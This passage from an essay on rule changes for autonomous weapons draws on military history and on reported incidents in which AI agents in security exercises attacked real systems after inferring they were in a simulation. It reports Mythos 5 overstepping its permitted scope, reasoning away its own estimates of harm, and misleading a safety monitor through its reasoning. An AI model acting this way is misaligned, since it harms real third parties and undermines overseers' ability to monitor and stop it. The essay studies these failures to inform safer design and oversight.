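The agents were assigned to break into computers within the exercise but forbidden to do so outside it, and only a network connection that should not have existed lay between the two. As in Beirut, the orders were current, and the signs of error were in the agents' surroundings.

Military orders often depend on assumptions about the situation, like "there is no internet access". For example, a commander may broadly permit firing in a valley because all civilians have left it. Whoever records such an assumption with the rules should also list the observations that would contradict it. If a model's instructions had read "you may attack anything you can reach, because nothing you can reach is real", they would at least have included the condition for the permission.

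The comparison with autonomous weapons has limits. These were software agents that wrote out their reasoning and chose among almost unlimited actions, while most autonomous weapons match sensor readings to a stored description. The models had been instructed to attack something, their usual filters were off, and nobody was hurt. Anthropic's evidence comes from seven runs by four versions of one company's models. The briefing was false from the start and the rules never changed during the runs, so the incidents show how agents respond to signs that their context is wrong, but little about how they would apply new rules once they received them.

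Some of the behaviour may also come from how these models were trained. Much of their training takes place in simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines them to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Anthropic also dropped some exercises from Mythos 5's training that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and now calls this a mistake. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated, so the test cannot show what they would do to a real target.

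One result probably applies to any weapon controlled by a language model. Researchers inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent when three of its own turns came after the message. An order that tightens the rules could lose its effect in the same way if it exists only as one message among many. A separate program that checks every action against the order, like Arkin's governor, would keep applying it however many messages followed.

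### How far a clue should move a machine

The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how much evidence an agent should need before it stops trusting its briefing. Suppose the briefing makes it 99 per cent likely that the setting is simulated, so the odds that it is real are 1 to 99. If the clues are independent and each is five times as likely to appear in a real setting as in a simulated one, each clue multiplies those odds by five.

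| Clues seen | Odds that the setting is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| Two | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| Three | 125 to 99 | 56% |

When to pause depends on the costs. Let a wrongful act cost 20 units and a pause cost 1 unit. If *p* is the probability that the setting is real, carrying on costs 20*p* on average, so the agent should pause when

$$20p > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 5\%$$

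One clue leaves the agent just short of the threshold, by a margin too small to rely on, and a second takes it well past. If a pause has a downside only when it was needless, the threshold drops to 1 in 21, or about 4.76 per cent, and one clue is just enough. Under either threshold, the agent should pause while it still considers a simulation at least four times as likely as reality. An agent that waits until the setting is probably real would carry on until the third clue.

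Mythos 5 once gave a figure close to this threshold, putting the probability that its target belonged to a real outsider at 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. This was typical. When it had admitted some chance of real harm and researchers pressed it, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent of the time. Because an agent can adjust the probability to suit the action, as Mythos 5 did, the commander should set the threshold before the mission. A part of the system that is not pursuing the task should estimate the probability, since copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence far better when they had not seen the history.

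The factor of five also needs care. Anthropic points out that test builders deliberately include realistic details, so a convincing login page is weak evidence of a real company. Clues can also share a cause, as the two Patriot reports near Karbala may have done. Ten websites with valid certificates are not ten independent clues if one test program could have faked them all.

Mythos 5 and the research model explained awkward evidence by assuming a more elaborate simulation, much as Onoda assumed a cleverer enemy. A complete replica of the internet would explain everything they saw, but it was never very likely. Suppose the briefing originally justified 99 per cent confidence in a simulation, with 98 points for an ordinary small test network and 1 point for a complete replica. Thousands of working websites would rule out the small network, leaving 1 point for the replica and 1 point for the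 real internet. Confidence in a simulation should then fall to 50 per cent.

If the machine is defending people under fire, however, a pause might do 10 units of harm instead of 1, and the threshold for pausing would rise from 5 to 50 per cent. The two clues that should stop a raid would then not be enough to stop a defence. Only someone who knows the mission can supply these figures, and they have to change when the mission does.

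### Detecting that something has changed

The clues in the example are already labelled, but a weapon has to find them in a stream of sensor data. Engineers have two main families of methods for this.

*Change-point detection* watches a series of measurements for the moment when their pattern shifts. The British statistician E. S. Page published a standard version, the cumulative sum, in 1954. Suppose a drone over a town counts an average of six shots an hour during the fighting, and its designers want to know if the rate has dropped to three. After each hour with *k* shots, the program updates a running total:

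$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ S_{\text{old}} + 3 - 0.69k)$$

The term 3 − 0.69*k* is the logarithm of how many times likelier that count is at the lower rate than at the higher one, so the program does the same arithmetic as the table, one hour at a time. Six shots in an hour reduce the total by about 1.2, though never below zero, and three shots add about 0.9. Suppose the program raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. If there are exactly three shots in every hour after the change, the alarm comes in the sixth hour.

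A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If the counts behave as the model assumes, false alarms come on average at least 148 hours apart with a threshold of 5 and at least 1,097 hours apart with a threshold of 7. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 therefore makes the guaranteed gap about seven times longer, but it delays the alarm by two hours, to the eighth hour. The longer gap is worth the delay for a patrol that lasts a month, but not if a ceasefire began in the first of those hours.

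The alarm means only that the microphone has picked up fewer shots. The two sides may have agreed to a truce, the fighters may have moved to the next valley to prepare an attack, or rain may have covered the microphone. The running total is the same in all three cases, though each calls for different rules.

*Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of identifying inputs that differ from the data on which a model was trained. Some methods look for low confidence, while others measure how far an input lies from familiar examples in the model's internal representation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither approach directly tests whether an input differs from the training data. A model can be uncertain about something familiar, such as a truck half hidden by smoke, and confident about something it has never seen,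 such as a relief lorry that resembles an army one. Distance can also mislead, because an input can be far from the usual examples and still belong to a known type. The paper finds that these errors cannot be removed within such methods. Larger models, more data and training on examples of strange inputs did not eliminate them, and methods that model the data directly have their own limits.

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs could not determine which rules apply, because it has no access to the decisions that change them. It may flag every image after the first snow of winter, though the orders are the same, and flag none after a truce changes the orders. An unusual input is still a reason to check the orders.

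When changes are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 drones each check their surroundings every ten minutes, which makes 14,400 checks a day. If the detector gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks, there will be about 14 false alarms a day. If a real unannounced change occurs once in ten days, and one drone detects it, staff will see about 144 false alarms for each real one. Pausing a drone for 20 minutes after each false alarm would take up only 0.2 per cent of the drones' time, but an officer would have to answer every alarm and would probably start dismissing them within a week. Requiring two alarms in a row would help against random errors, but not against errors caused by snow, which is still there ten minutes later.

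Anthropic's first scan for further incidents covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access, including the run with Opus 4.6. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, just under 2 per cent, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is about 2.3 million flags for each incident, though most were not strictly errors, since a transcript can mention a web address for innocent reasons.

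A second stage of this kind is hard to avoid, but it can also fail. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the laboratories' incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. Anthropic later tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Headquarters could make the same mistake if it judged a weapon's conduct by the weapon's own description of the situation, so whoever reviews an alarm should check what the weapon sensed and did before reading its explanation.

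## What the cases share and what they imply for design

Before a weapon behaves differently under new rules, someone has to notice that circumstances have changed, decide what the new rules are, and transmit them. Whoever receives the order has to believe it, update the weapon's settings if there are any, and act on it. Each of the following cases failed mainly at one of these six steps.

| Case | Direction of the change | Announced? | Link that failed |
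|---|---|---|---|
| Beirut airport, 1983 | Loosening, which the marines needed and did not get | No | Deciding |
| Belet Huen, 1993 | Loosening, by an officer without the authority | By word of mouth | Deciding |
| National Guard in Los Angeles, 1992 | Tightening | Yes | Transmitting |
| Marines in Compton, 1992 | Tightening, from battle to policing | Yes | Acting |
| Haditha, 2005 | Tightening, compared with Fallujah | Yes, but training contradicted it | Acting |
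| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | None | Not applicable | Setting |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Loosening, from standby to ready | Yes | Setting |
| U-853, 1945 | Tightening | Yes | Transmitting, probably |
| Hiroo Onoda, 1945–74 | Tightening | Yes, many times | Believing |
| AI agents in security tests, 2026 | Tightening, which a false briefing hid | No | Noticing |

Only two of the ten cases failed in transmission, so better radios would have done little for the other eight. A chain of six links also fails more often than any single link. If each link worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would work about 74 per cent of the time, and making one link perfect would raise that only to 77 per cent. The table can't show how often rule changes go wrong in general, because those that go well rarely lead to an inquiry.

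The cases also point to different remedies, and no simple default, such as firing less or obeying faster, would have worked in all of them. Looser rules would have helped in Beirut, but most of the other cases called for tighter ones. Onoda trusted messages too little, while the command centre near Karbala trusted two reports from similar radars too much. In Somalia, personal judgement led some subordinates not to pass Major Seward's order on to their soldiers, but it also led Lieutenant-Colonel Mathieu to let troops shoot thieves.

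Many of the cases involve misplaced confidence. The marines in Compton thought they understood "cover me", and the Guard's operations cell thought it still worked for the governor. Both groups were sure, so they did not ask for clarification.

### When a machine should ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot does better by letting a person stop it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is, while the person knows.

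Suppose a weapon is considering a strike that is worth +10 if its rules still allow it and −20 if they have changed. The weapon puts the probability that they still allow it at 0.9. Doing nothing is worth 0. The average values are:

$$\text{Act: } 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7$$

$$\text{Ask an informed officer: } 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$$

Asking is worth 2 more because the officer stops the strike in the one case in ten where it would be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the person chooses rationally, asking is never worse than acting, and is better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

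If the weapon's software assigns a probability of 100% to its old rules still applying, it calculates the same value, 10, for acting and for asking an officer first. If the rules have in fact changed, the officer would have prevented a loss of 20, but the calculation leaves that out. Even a small penalty for asking then makes acting score higher. An expiring permission avoids this problem because the weapon has to request authorization again at a set time, whatever probability its software assigns to the old rules.

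Most weapons do not calculate values like these, so the game is mainly a tool for their designers, who have to decide in advance when the weapon must ask a human. Designers also have to allow for officers who are less helpful than the person in the game.

An officer may be slow to answer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original game assumes asking loses nothing. If the target can do 3 units of harm while the weapon waits, asking is worth only 6, and acting is better.

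An officer may also be mistaken. If the officer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the right answer is, asking is worth 9 − 11*e*, which still beats acting as long as *e* is below about 18 per cent. As an extreme example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Their model of human error is too optimistic for war, because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. The Patriot crews made their worst mistakes when a missile seemed to be seconds away. Asking also won't reveal the change if the officer has missed the same order as the weapon.

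Usually the officer and the weapon each have information the other lacks. The officer has heard about the truce, and the weapon's sensors have detected the truck. Garber and colleagues show that in such cases a machine that always asks a person before acting may do worse than one that sometimes acts without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In one example, an assistant has a program for deleting files that suits either the old or the new version of an operating system, and only the user knows which version is running. If the assistant always asks before running the program, and the user doesn't know which kind it is, the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old-style program without asking, since a mismatch does little harm, and asks only about the new-style one, which could crash the computer. If the assistant could tell the user which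 program it had, the average would be 2. A weapon's request to its operator should therefore include its picture of the situation and its reason for asking.

Partial fixes can backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the best strategy had the machine defer less often when the person was given more information or the machine less. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) solves a related game in which the person also chooses whether to supervise. The game leaves out effects that last from one decision to the next, which matter when one wrongful strike can end a truce.

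The hardest case is when the weapon cannot reach an officer. It must then choose between acting, worth 7, and doing nothing, worth 0. These values are a poor guide if the weapon lost contact just before a truce. Losing contact may itself be evidence that the rules have changed, and if the probability that they still allow the strike falls below two-thirds, doing nothing is better. The result also depends heavily on the assumed harm. If the harm from a wrongful strike is set at 100 instead of 20, acting is worth −1 even at a probability of 0.9. A commander should make these choices before the mission and put them in the weapon's orders.

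### Tightening alone, loosening only on orders

A simple rule for those orders is to let a machine tighten its rules of engagement on its own evidence but loosen them only on an authenticated human order.

Commanders already work under something similar. Cole and colleagues write that commanders may restrict the rules they receive but not exceed them, and that anyone who doubts that the rules suit the situation should request a change at once. Senior American commanders sometimes withhold even the power to add restrictions from their subordinates, according to *Rules of Engagement*. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) proposed "minimally-just autonomy" for machines, which uses AI to avert attacks on protected sites and symbols and on people who signal surrender.

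The Pentagon once had a narrow rule of this kind for lost contact. Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that lost its link could engage only targets an operator had already chosen. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), omits that clause. Scharre (2023) reads the current version's limits on time and area as ruling out weapons without such limits. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that a presidential memo in June ordered an update of the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days to complete it, but Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence by November that it had done so. The update would be a good place to restore the clause and extend it to autonomous weapons.

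Software needs an exact meaning for "tighter". Let *P*(A) be the set of acts that rules A permit. New rules B are tighter than A if they permit nothing that A forbids:

$$P(B) \subseteq P(A)$$

Many changes tighten the rules in some ways and loosen them in others. An order that moves a patrol from the west bank of a river to the east bank removes some targets and adds others. The weapon should drop the old targets at once and wait for confirmation before it attacks any new ones. In the meantime it may do only what both sets of rules permit, *P*(A) ∩ *P*(B), which here allows no attack on either bank. Broader definitions and lower thresholds also enlarge the set of permitted actions.

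A weapon that has paused itself also needs a way to resume, or a false alarm, such as a flock of birds, could end its mission. Resuming does not loosen the rules if the human authorization for the attack is still in force. A human or a timer set beforehand by the commander should end the pause, not the weapon's own reasoning, since Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned away its doubts.

The rule would have helped in only some of the ten cases. It would have blocked Mathieu's new definition of a hostile act and made the launchers near Karbala wait for a second confirmation. It would have let a machine in Haditha stop after the first house. It could have stopped the AI agents if something other than the agents had judged the evidence. It would not have fixed the rules in Beirut, where a machine could only have reported that they no longer matched the danger. It would have done little to protect the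 Tornado, because the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

### Confirming new rules before force resumes

An authentic order can still produce the wrong behaviour if the weapon's settings do not match it, as the Patriot launch near Karbala showed. A weapon that receives a new set of rules should therefore go through these steps before it attacks anything:

1. Check who sent the order and whether it is current.
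2. Apply every new restriction immediately.
3. Check that a sensor or a person can supply each fact the rules depend on.
4. Run the new rules without firing, and show an officer what the weapon would do to each object now in view.
5. Do the same for a few standard cases, such as an aid lorry, an ambulance and a crew with their hands up.
6. Resume attacks only after the officer confirms, and only until a stated time.

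The trial run in step 4 fits the directive's requirement that an interface clearly indicate "which actions the system will perform". Step 5 is necessary because an hour later the weapon may encounter something that was not in view during the trial.

All this takes time, and an officer under fire will be tempted to skip it. Staff can shorten the delay by testing likely rule sets before the mission, so the officer only has to check the objects in view. Restrictions take effect in step 2, so a slow confirmation delays only new attacks.

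### Four objections

Restraint can get people killed, such as the drivers in a convoy that a drone stops guarding because the street has gone quiet. A pause should therefore suspend only the authority to attack, as when a permission expires. In its definition of failure, the Department of Defense similarly explains that reducing risk to an acceptable level does not mean never engaging a target. But keeping the authority to defend is also risky, because the Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's airmen was using it. That authority needs limits on what it protects, against which threats and at what range, and it should not allow a drone with nobody aboard to shoot people to save itself.

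An enemy can fake signs of peace. Militiamen could stop firing for an hour, or hang white flags on their gun trucks and drive closer. The directive lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so designers have to expect such tricks. Under the proposed rule, a fake sign can suspend attacks but cannot give the weapon a new target. If a commander allows two 20-minute pauses a day for general signs such as silence, fakes can suspend attacks for at most 40 minutes, or just under 3 per cent of the day. The enemy may choose the worst 40 minutes, which is another reason to keep the authority to defend. But signs of surrender from a particular crew should always stop an attack on that crew, however many earlier crews have cheated, because the law protects people who really surrender.

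Constant questions can swamp the officers who answer them. In the off-switch example, asking gains 2 units when the weapon is 90 per cent certain but only 0.2 when it is 99 per cent certain. If each question uses officer attention worth half a unit, the weapon should ask only when its certainty is below 97.5 per cent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use. The proposed rule reduces the load, because a machine that tightens its own rules has to notify someone but need not wait for an answer. Twelve drones that see the same empty street can also send a single question. Neither measure solves the problem of frequent false alarms.

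Commanders can be wrong. Grimal and Pollard ask in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* whether a machine should refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful or breaches the rules of engagement. Under the proposed rule, the machine may refuse an order to fire but never an order to stop. It must report a refusal immediately so that a person can take over. A machine could refuse by mistake, for instance if its software classifies a rag on an aerial as a white flag. An officer should be able to correct the classification but not to switch off the ban on shooting people who surrender.

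This does not address every concern about obedience. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules for hostilities better than people do. An army that used them could lose people like the sergeants who held back Seward's order, because a machine can refuse only what its designers or training have prepared it to recognize.

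If two officers with equal authority send conflicting orders, the weapon can do what both permit and report the conflict. This should be temporary, since Cole and colleagues warn against settling for the lowest common denominator in a coalition and recommend negotiating instead. Where an attack needs several officers' approval, Blycha and colleagues would collect it through separate systems, so that an enemy who compromised one system could not authorize force. This would delay the attack, and one unreachable officer may block it.

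According to Constantin, the June memo bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed. A company that finds a dangerous fault must therefore persuade an officer to stop the weapon, so each force needs someone on duty who can receive such a warning and act on it.

### An evening on an aid route

In this invented mission, an armed drone guards a road used by food lorries. Headquarters controls it by satellite, and soldiers escorting the lorries can reach it by short-range radio. A militia has been attacking the road with gun trucks, but a ceasefire will begin at 18:00. The drone has three states:

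- *Attack.* It may attack the militia's gun trucks inside a marked zone. It may also defend the lorries as in Guard.
- *Guard.* It may shoot down drones that approach the lorries. It may fire at people or vehicles only if the escort's commander orders it to defend someone.
- *Confirm.* It may do only what Guard allows while an officer checks new rules.

The directive calls such conditions operating states. It says that changing how a system moves between them may require new tests of the whole system, so having few states is sensible.

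| Time | Event | State and permitted acts | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | Headquarters sends order 42, a ceasefire from 18:00 | Attack, until 18:00 | Drone acknowledges the order and its start time |
| 17:46 | Drone releases a guided munition at a gun truck, due to strike at 17:54 | Attack | Drone reports the target and the expected time |
| 17:50 | Satellite link fails | Guard; no new attacks, but the munition may continue | Drone tells the escort and calls headquarters every minute |
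| 17:53 | Truck drives off, and the munition would now reach it at 18:02 | Guard; drone diverts the munition to empty ground | Munition confirms that it has disarmed |
| 18:00 | Ceasefire begins | Guard | Drone tells the escort that its permission to attack has ended |
| 18:07 | A man with a rifle stands 150 metres from the first lorry | Guard; drone may watch and warn | Drone sends his picture and position to the escort |
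| 18:20 | Satellite link returns | Guard | Drone sends its log, state and rule version |
| 18:30 | Headquarters sends order 43, which permits attacks east of a bridge until 19:00 | Confirm | Drone lists what it would attack |
| 18:34 | Officer confirms a smaller area | Attack, in that area until 19:00 | Drone reports its new settings |

The drone stops launching attacks at 17:50, although its permission runs until 18:00. Its commander had ordered this for any loss of contact within half an hour of an announced change, because the two sides might bring the ceasefire forward. If order 42 had never arrived, the drone would have stayed in Attack until 18:00, when its permission would still have lapsed because headquarters had not renewed it.

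The munition may continue at 17:50 because it should strike before the ceasefire at 18:00. A more cautious commander could order the drone to divert it as soon as the link fails. The munition also carries its own cut-off time, in case someone shoots down the drone guiding it. For a missile that nobody can divert, the latest release time is the start of the ceasefire minus the flight time and the possible clock error. With a 45-second flight and clocks that may differ by 15 seconds, the drone must fire by 17:59:00.

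The man with the rifle may be a farmer, a fighter going home or someone about to attack. The drone's camera cannot show which, but the escort's commander can call out to him, ask the driver who the man is, or move the lorries. If the man aims at a driver, the commander can shoot him or order the drone to. If the short-range radio has failed too, the drone does not fire, and the soldiers have to defend the driver themselves. Someone could die because of that restriction. But letting the drone shoot people on its own judgement would add a new kind of target, which could require a new senior review under the directive. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants states to ban drones from doing this.

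When contact returns, the drone at first stays in Guard. It receives a renewal that headquarters sent just before the link failed, but rejects it because the renewal expired at 18:00. Blycha and colleagues describe a similar handover for a fictional, unarmed search-and-rescue drone. That drone refuses manoeuvres outside its stored rules while out of contact, then returns its records and accepts any withdrawal of its authority when the link is restored.

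Order 43 is genuine. One militia faction has broken the ceasefire east of the bridge, and headquarters wants the drone to stop that faction's gun trucks. The trial run lists two trucks. An officer knows from a phone call that one of them belongs to another faction and is taking wounded men to hospital, which the drone cannot detect from above. The officer shrinks the area to exclude that truck, repeats the trial run and confirms the order. This takes four minutes, during which the drone can still defend the lorries.
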